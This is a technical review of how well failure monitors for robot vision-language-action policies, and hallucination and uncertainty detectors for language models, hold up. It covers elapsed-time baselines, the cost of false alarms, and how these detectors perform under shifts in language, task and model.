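A monitor can have a high AUROC and still interrupt the robot constantly. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. They trained a linear probe on the policy's activations to recognize the last steps before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe separated the final 15 steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. On runs with a shifted camera image, the same probe's AUROC was 0.689.

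The probe at layer 16 raised 3.32 separate warnings per run on runs with normal images, even though Mahato and Ren had set its threshold on those same runs. Its training data also included the same tasks and starting positions. The steps before a failure tend to come late in a run, so a score that only rose with time could also have done well on the main test.

### Watching where the policy looks

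Darwish and colleagues monitor a VLA's attention, the weight it gives each part of the image, adjusted for its influence on the next movement. They divide this attention among four groups: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. In a successful run of "put the bowl on the plate", attention typically moves between the gripper, bowl and plate as the task advances.

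The monitor compares the current run with a successful one. Since one run may be slower than another, it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of a sequence to find the best match without changing their order. It checks whether the run so far matches the start of the successful run, and whether the whole pattern has appeared yet. If either measure stays abnormal for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot.

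The tests used reworded instructions in simulation, with a limit of 20 seconds per run:

| Policy | Failures caught | False stops | Median time of stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (5%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (3%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4%) | 5.0 s |

For three of the policies, the median stop came about halfway to the time limit. In most of the missed failures, the robot attended to the right object but failed to grasp it, and its attention doesn't show when a grip is a centimeter off. These runs used exact object outlines from the simulator. When a separate vision model drew the outlines, the share of failures caught fell by up to five percentage points.

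Reworded instructions mainly test whether a policy identifies the right task, and an attention monitor should be best at detecting failures of that kind. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well when failures typically come from slippery objects or badly placed cameras.

### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train a linear probe to read from π0.5's activations how much of the task remains. The training data need only successful runs, which label themselves: the share remaining is 1 at the start, 0 at the end and falls evenly in between. The monitor then computes:

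score = share remaining according to the probe − (1 − elapsed steps ÷ average length of a successful run)

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, a robot should have 40% of the task left at step 60. If the probe reads 70% left, the score is 0.3 and the robot is behind schedule.

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures each monitor had caught by a given point in the run, at a false-positive rate of 5%. One of the monitors, Robometer, is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to judge progress from video. For this test, they also trained it on runs of the same robot.

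| Monitor | By 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

All four monitors had AUROCs above 0.90 on whole runs, but each caught less than 40% of the failures by the halfway point. Some of the missed failures may not have begun by then, but an operator who wanted to step in that early would still have had no warning of most failures.

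In tests of six tasks on a real robot arm, results depended heavily on the task. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, the progress probe had an average AUROC of 0.81 for telling failed moments from normal ones, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect and 0.60 for SAFE. The ranking was less clear when the monitors had trained on all six tasks. The plain mean of the six task results is 0.72 for the progress probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, but the paper reports overall figures of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it did not. With 20 runs per task, a difference that large suggests that individual figures are weak evidence.

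### Seven monitors on the same real runs

Most of these papers use their own tasks and thresholds, so their figures are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues recorded a real robot running π0.5 policies on three tasks and applied seven monitors to the same recordings. Their own monitor, ReAP, learns from labeled successes and failures and scores both the current scene and the predicted one.

The task columns give time-weighted accuracy, which rewards early alarms. Balanced accuracy is the mean over the three tasks. The times include the 67 milliseconds the policy takes.

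| Monitor | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes | Balanced accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 224 ms |
| ACCEL (uncertainty while planning) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 88 ms |
| Random network distillation | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 83 ms |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 77 ms |
| FIPER | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 225 ms |
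| SAFE | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 67 ms |
| ReAP | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 81 ms |

The two monitors that learned from failures, SAFE and ReAP, have the highest averages. Their data may explain this as much as their design does, because the other five had no failed runs to learn from. Labeling some failures looks worthwhile for an engineer who can collect them safely. SAFE also adds almost no delay, while STAC and FIPER have to sample many plans at each check.

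No monitor was reliable on all three tasks. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.80 on picking cubes, as good as ReAP's, but 0.51 on folding cloth, no better than chance. STAC, which did well on the chair in its developers' tests, was weak on two of these tasks. In these tests, it ran without the vision-language model that Sentinel pairs with it.

### How well does a clock do?

In most of these tests, successful runs end early and failed ones continue until the time limit, as in the simulated household where the step number predicted an agent's failure. An alarm that uses only elapsed time, and sounds once a run has lasted longer than the usual successful run, will therefore catch nearly every failure and stop few successes.

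In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a clock can score. On FIPER's published runs, they replaced its score with the number of elapsed steps and kept the calibration and alarm rules. The last column gives FIPER's balanced accuracy on runs still going after a quarter of the longest run's length, counting only alarms raised by then. The clock always scores 0.5 on this test.

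| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted | FIPER after a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Folding a rope | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | too few runs |

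The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. In PushT, every failed run lasted until the limit of 38 steps. Both monitors caught nearly all the failures, but FIPER raised an alarm in 56% of the successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock.

The clock scores much lower on time-weighted accuracy, because its alarms come late. It never did significantly better than FIPER on this measure, and it did clearly worse on stacking blocks and folding rope. That supports the measure Römer and colleagues proposed, although an alarm at a fixed time can still score well on it. An alarm at the best fixed step, chosen with hindsight, would have slightly beaten FIPER on two tasks.

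Li and colleagues also derive the highest balanced accuracy that any rule based only on the step number can reach:

limit = ½ × (1 + D)

D is the largest amount, at any step, by which the share of successful runs that have ended exceeds the share of failed runs that have ended. If 95% of successful runs and none of the failed ones have ended by step 30, the limit is 0.975. The calculation needs only the lengths of the runs. In 21 of 25 published sets of runs from FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, the limit was at least 0.76.

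Li and colleagues confirmed the cause in a controlled test. They recorded 816 new runs of a VLA called GR00T N1.7 and changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.965 when runs stopped at success and 0.500 when all runs had the same length.

Differences in run length can also raise the AUROC of a score that has nothing to do with time. Lee and Har, and Bhardwaj and colleagues, both rate a whole run by its highest score. Suppose the score is pure noise, successful runs last 100 steps and failed runs last 300. If we compare one run of each kind, the highest of the 400 values falls in the failed run three times out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75. This effect can raise every score's AUROC, but it can't explain why one score beats another on the same runs. The progress score also has time built in. In the example with an average of 100 steps, a run that reaches step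 150 scores at least 0.5 even if the probe's output corresponds to a finished task.

### What remains of early warning

Comparing only runs that are still going removes the advantage of using elapsed time to predict failure, and FIPER loses most of its accuracy. After a quarter of the maximum run length, FIPER was better than chance on the two block tasks but not on PushT. STAC scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on ten simulated PushT settings from Sentinel's published data. On the real chair task, elapsed time alone scored 0.90 over full runs, above STAC and slightly below GPT-4o's 0.95. With 20 runs, the gap between elapsed time and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance.

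Checking for alarms a quarter of the way through a run is a hard test for a monitor that detects failures as they happen. A robot that will drop a block near the end may be doing everything right at that point, so an alarm would not be justified. Checking later helps a little. On the block-sorting task, FIPER's balanced accuracy rose from 0.55 at a quarter of the run to 0.63 at half. A fairer test would compare the time of each alarm with the time the run went wrong, but few published data sets record when that happened.

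In GR00T runs that were still going, a score for how unfamiliar the image looked still predicted the outcome to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.73 at a quarter of the maximum run length, 0.76 at half and 0.68 at three quarters. But much of this information may also be available without a camera. In another test of 1,248 runs of equal length, adding image novelty to a monitor that already used the robot's position and movements raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, below the 0.02 that Li and colleagues had set as the smallest gain of practical value.

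*SAFE* handles duration differently, by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. Run length then can't help a monitor tell failures from successes within a task, but a monitor can still score well across tasks by recognizing which ones fail often. On one set of SAFE's published runs, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.843. Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the classifiers' performance comes from recognizing hard tasks.

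The audit did not cover the attention monitor, but its failed runs also lasted until the time limit. Its result for π0.5 is still hard to explain by duration alone. The median stop came after 5.0 seconds, the earliest the rule allows, with 4% false stops. A timer could match that only if nearly all successful runs finished within five seconds. Duration is a more plausible explanation for the results on the other three policies, where stops came at around ten seconds.

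A monitor can reasonably use elapsed time, since a robot that has run longer than almost every successful run should probably stop. But a timeout can do this with one line of code, so a monitor that needs a neural network and several extra plans per step is worth using only if it warns earlier than a timeout or raises fewer false alarms.

### The price of a false stop

An early alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESCUE*. They saved the state of a simulation at many points in each run and continued from there in different ways, 128,340 times in all, to see what would have happened with and without an intervention.

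One of the interventions was to stop the robot and start again. Even with an idealized detector, this saved effort overall only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%. A made-up example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of 100 runs, and each correct alarm saves 10 seconds of pointless movement, or 50 seconds in total. If each false alarm wastes 15 seconds, four of them among the 95 successful runs waste 60 seconds, which is more than the correct alarms save.

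The attention monitor's false-stop rates of 3% to 5% are around or above this limit, and FIPER's 35% is far above it. The limit applies to the policies and tasks that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues simulated, where only the cost of completing the task was at stake. Many more false stops are justified for a robot that fails in half its runs or can injure somebody.

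## What happens to these signals when the data change?

An engineer builds and tests a monitor on one set of data, and people then use it on another. The inputs may change, such as when users start writing in another language. The task may change or get harder, so that the model fails more often. Or a developer may replace the model and keep the old monitor. Any of these changes can make the score worse at ranking answers, make the threshold wrong for the new data, or both. The threshold is easier to fix, because an engineer can move it after labeling some new answers, whereas a score that no longer ranks answers well has to be retrained or replaced.

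### The same threshold, more errors

Suppose an engineer uses test questions, 90% of them on familiar subjects, to set a threshold at which 5% of a system's answers are wrong. Later, half of the users' questions are on unfamiliar subjects. The model, the score and the threshold stay the same. Within each group, the system still answers the same share of questions as before, with the same error rate.

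| Per 1,000 questions | Test: 900 familiar, 100 unfamiliar | Use: 500 familiar, 500 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions answered | 630 (18 wrong) | 350 (10 wrong) |
| Unfamiliar questions answered | 50 (16 wrong) | 250 (80 wrong) |
| Error rate among answers | 34 of 680, or 5% | 90 of 600, or 15% |

The error rate triples, from 5% to 15%, only because the mix of questions has changed. Conformal guarantees fail in the same way when the new data are not exchangeable with the old. To get back to 5%, the engineer needs a stricter threshold or a separate one for each group of questions.

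### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of uncertainty scores on data that differed from the training data. They trained classifiers on photographs, newsgroup posts and records of clicks on advertisements. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. For the advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the entries in each test record with random ones.

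One of the methods was temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier. It divides all the logits by a single number, chosen so that the probabilities match the observed frequencies on held-out data. This worked well on ordinary and slightly distorted test images, but the calibration error rose considerably as the distortion got stronger. A single number can correct the average overconfidence on the held-out data, but it couldn't correct overconfidence that changed with the amount of distortion. On the altered advertising data, the rescaled probabilities had a worse Brier score than the original ones.

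Ovadia and colleagues found that every method got worse as the shift increased, including deep ensembles. Ensembles still did best on most of the data, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help with moderate or strong distortion. This is some evidence against Abe and colleagues' argument that a larger network can replace an ensemble, although Abe and colleagues compared networks that performed equally well and Ovadia and colleagues did not.

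A shift can also damage the ranking. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) found this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* when they mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a dataset where each answer is a piece of a given passage. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the others.

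When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets, so the same score could go with a fairly safe answer or a doubtful one. This was mostly a problem when SQuAD questions were mixed with questions from another dataset. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all from another dataset, the model's own confidence worked about as well as the method that Kamath and colleagues proposed.

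The method trains a second classifier to predict whether an answer is right, using the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The training data combine SQuAD with a third dataset, which stands in for unfamiliar questions that a developer could foresee. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers right.

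| Score | Coverage at 80% right | Coverage at 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Second classifier, trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Second classifier, trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

Most of the gain came from the second classifier itself, and the unfamiliar training data added only two to three percentage points. Removing passage length from the classifier's inputs lowered coverage from 56% to 52%. Passage length differs between datasets, so the classifier probably used it partly to recognize unfamiliar questions. Length would not help it recognize unfamiliar questions that come with passages of the usual length.

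Kamath and colleagues also found that when samples of the actual new data were available, it was better to add them to the question-answering model's training data and use that model's own probability than to train a second classifier on them.

The accuracy of object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, can fall sharply while their uncertainty scores rise only moderately. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested three detectors on ordinary photographs and on six sets of unusual images, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The table gives their results with Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy is measured by mean average precision, a standard score on which 1 is perfect.

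| Detector | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, tattoos | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.27 | 0.06 | −76% | +97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.50 | 0.16 | −69% | +22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.45 | 0.14 | −69% | +33% |

The changes in entropy are not directly comparable across detectors, because Müller and colleagues computed one entropy over all the classes for Faster R-CNN but averaged a separate yes-or-no entropy for each class for the other two. Even so, a 22% rise in entropy is a weak warning when accuracy has fallen by more than two thirds.

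Entropy also was not always higher on harder images. Faster R-CNN was less accurate on sketches than on pictures of handmade objects (0.06 against 0.10), but its entropy was lower on the sketches (1.31 against 1.51). The entropy figures cover only objects the detector reported with enough confidence, so objects it missed completely do not affect them.

### More errors with nearly the same ranking

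Changing the language makes the inputs unfamiliar and usually makes the model fail more often. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four open models the same factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu. Detectors trained on the models' activations for Urdu answers still had an average AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the English detectors.

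Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors are fairly robust, which is true of how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. But a threshold carried over from English would let through far more errors. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, the system gives 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones, an error rate of 5%. If only 300 are right, the AUROC is the same, but the system gives 285 right answers and 140 wrong ones, an error rate of 33%.

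When Datta and colleagues trained detectors only on English, the average AUROC of a detector that uses the model's attention fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.52 in Urdu, which is close to chance. Training on all the languages together raised the Urdu AUROC to 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a detector trained on Urdu alone. A developer can therefore use one detector for several languages, but needs labeled answers in each.

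The labels were also less reliable outside English. Datta and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. This rule agreed with human judgment in more than 95% of the English cases they checked, but in about 88% of the cases in other languages.

### New tasks

A trained probe can learn patterns that hold only for the kind of question in its training data. In 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, for example, the classifier did worse on question sets it had not been trained on.

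Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report better transfer in *DRIFT*. Their probe is a small neural network that reads one of the model's middle layers, whereas the 2024 classifier was linear and read the last layer. They trained the probe on one of four question sets and tested it on the others, always using the same layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the probe read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer.

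The researchers conclude that one detector could serve many kinds of question without retraining. Their evidence is narrower, because all four question sets test knowledge and three consist of short factual questions. An engineer would still have to check the threshold on each new set.

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried a larger change of task. They trained detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, without changing the model. The seven benchmarks cover factual questions, conversations, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. Four ordinary trained detectors, including SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes, averaged AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. InterrogateLLM, which needs no training and checks whether the model can reconstruct the question from its answer, averaged 0.72.

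Trained probes did best in *OpenHalDet*, where their training data came from the same datasets as the test questions. The two results are consistent if a probe's advantage depends on having labels for the task it is tested on. That could also explain Bhatnagar and colleagues' better results, since their question sets resemble one another more closely.

### Detectors that repeat an old error rate

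A trained detector can also mark too many or too few errors when errors are more or less common in new data than in its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) collects 6,461 texts from six tasks, including summaries, translations and biographies, in which people had marked the unsupported or false words. A detector trained on RAGTruth, which contains few errors, marked too few in other summaries. Another, trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the texts contain an error, marked too many in question sets where errors are rare.

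The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both missed errors and false alarms, for three sets of summaries.

| Summaries | Wrong words | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | GPT-5-mini with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 3% | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| FaithBench | 15% | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Texts by older models | 47% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

GPT-5-mini, which had instructions but no special training for this task, was steadier. It averaged 0.50 over the six tasks, slightly below the RAGTruth detector's 0.52. But that detector's average benefits from RAGTruth's own test data, which supply all the examples for two tasks and some for a third. When GPT-5-mini answered without reasoning first, its average fell to 0.43.

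A detector tends to get a higher F1 score when it marks errors about as often as they occur. Huang and Lane average F1 over texts, and a text without errors appears to get a perfect score if the detector marks nothing. A detector that never marked anything would then score only about 0.09 on the summaries by older models, 91% of which contain an error, but much more where most texts are clean. The results therefore don't show whether a low score comes from a poor ranking or a badly placed threshold, and some of these detectors might do much better with a new threshold. Annotators also followed different rules in different collections, which would lower a detector's score on unfamiliar data even if the detector worked as intended.

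If an engineer knows the new error rate, Bayes' rule can correct a detector's probabilities:

corrected odds = detector's odds × (odds of an error in use ÷ odds of an error in training)

Suppose 96% of the training texts contained an error (odds of 24 to 1), and the detector gives a new text a 90% chance of containing one (9 to 1). If half of the texts in use contain an error, the corrected odds are 9 × (1 ÷ 24), or 0.375 to 1, which is a probability of 27%. The detector's 90% was evidence that the text was clean, because it was below the 96% error rate in training. The correction assumes that texts with and without errors each still look like their counterparts in training. It doesn't change the order in which the detector ranks texts.

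### A new model under an old probe

A linear probe's weights fit one model's activations. In an unrelated model, the number at the same position in the activation vector represents something else, so there is no reason to expect the probe to work. Deng and colleagues tested this on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families by training detectors on two families and applying them to the third.

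| Detector | New model family | New benchmark, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary trained detectors | 0.50–0.52 | 0.64–0.68 |
| InterrogateLLM (no training) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The ordinary detectors did no better than guessing on a new model family, but still did somewhat better than guessing on a new benchmark. Because activations can differ in length between models, the researchers had to convert them to a common length. This conversion does not explain the failure, because the detectors also failed in a pilot test with three models whose activations were the same length.

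CHORD, the detector that Deng and colleagues propose, relies on comparisons between activations:

1. It takes the activations at several layers and tokens and cuts them into blocks.
2. It compares every pair of blocks by their positions and by how similar their contents are.
3. A neural network combines these comparisons into a probability that the answer is true.
4. At each step of training, one of the training models plays the part of an unknown model, and the procedure favors changes that also help on that model.

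CHORD is based on the idea that the similarity between two blocks may mean the same thing in different models, even though the individual numbers do not. It had the highest AUROC in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Without the network that uses the comparisons, its average AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.71, about the level of the best untrained method, and without the fourth step it fell to 0.73. Deng and colleagues point out that they never changed the model and the benchmark at the same time. The method also needs the new model's activations, which users of a closed model don't have.

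Many developers replace a model with a further-trained version of the same one. This is a smaller change than switching to another model family, so an old probe may stay more accurate, but the old alarm threshold may no longer be suitable. In Liu's tests of Qwen3-14B, for example, further training lowered the entropy of the model's token choices. After such an update, a monitor with a fixed threshold on token entropy would raise fewer alarms even if the model made just as many errors.

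Obeso and colleagues tested one way around the problem. They kept the probe on its original model and ran the new model's answers through that model.

### Are untrained scores more robust?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is more robust than a trained detector because it does not depend on labeled examples of past errors. The results on new model families support this, at least for ranking. Across Deng and colleagues' eight models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.70 and perplexity 0.65, and neither varied much from model to model. But scores that need no training can also perform poorly. Stated confidence averaged only 0.53, about as low as the trained detectors that had failed.

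An untrained score can still need a different threshold when the data change. When a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model named capital cities in Datta and colleagues' study, the average entropy of its token probabilities was 0.33 in English and 1.76 in Urdu. Some of this increase is justified, because the model made many more mistakes in Urdu. But Datta and colleagues point out that tokenizers split languages like Urdu into more and rarer tokens, which spreads the probabilities further. A threshold set on English answers could therefore reject many correct answers in Urdu.

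Semantic entropy isn't fitted to the old model, but it also continues to miss consistent errors. Its AUROC can therefore fall if these make up a larger share of a new model's errors. Tan and colleagues found that their share was larger in larger models.

Untrained scores can fall behind trained detectors once labels for the new data are available. In Datta and colleagues' tests, activation-based detectors trained on answers in the same language outperformed both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT in all five languages. An untrained score is therefore a sensible choice for the first days after a change, before anyone has labeled new answers, but a newly trained probe may well be better after that.

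### Noticing the change

Operators can monitor drift without labels by tracking how often the system declines to answer, but this may reveal little. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar subjects, the share of questions declined rises only from 32% to 40%, while the error rate among the answers triples.

Checking a random sample of recent answers is more informative. If the error rate is still 5%, a sample of 100 answers will contain ten or more errors less than 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 15%, the sample will contain that many about 94% of the time. This is enough to detect a large change in the error rate, but an estimate of the AUROC based on only ten or fifteen errors would be very imprecise.
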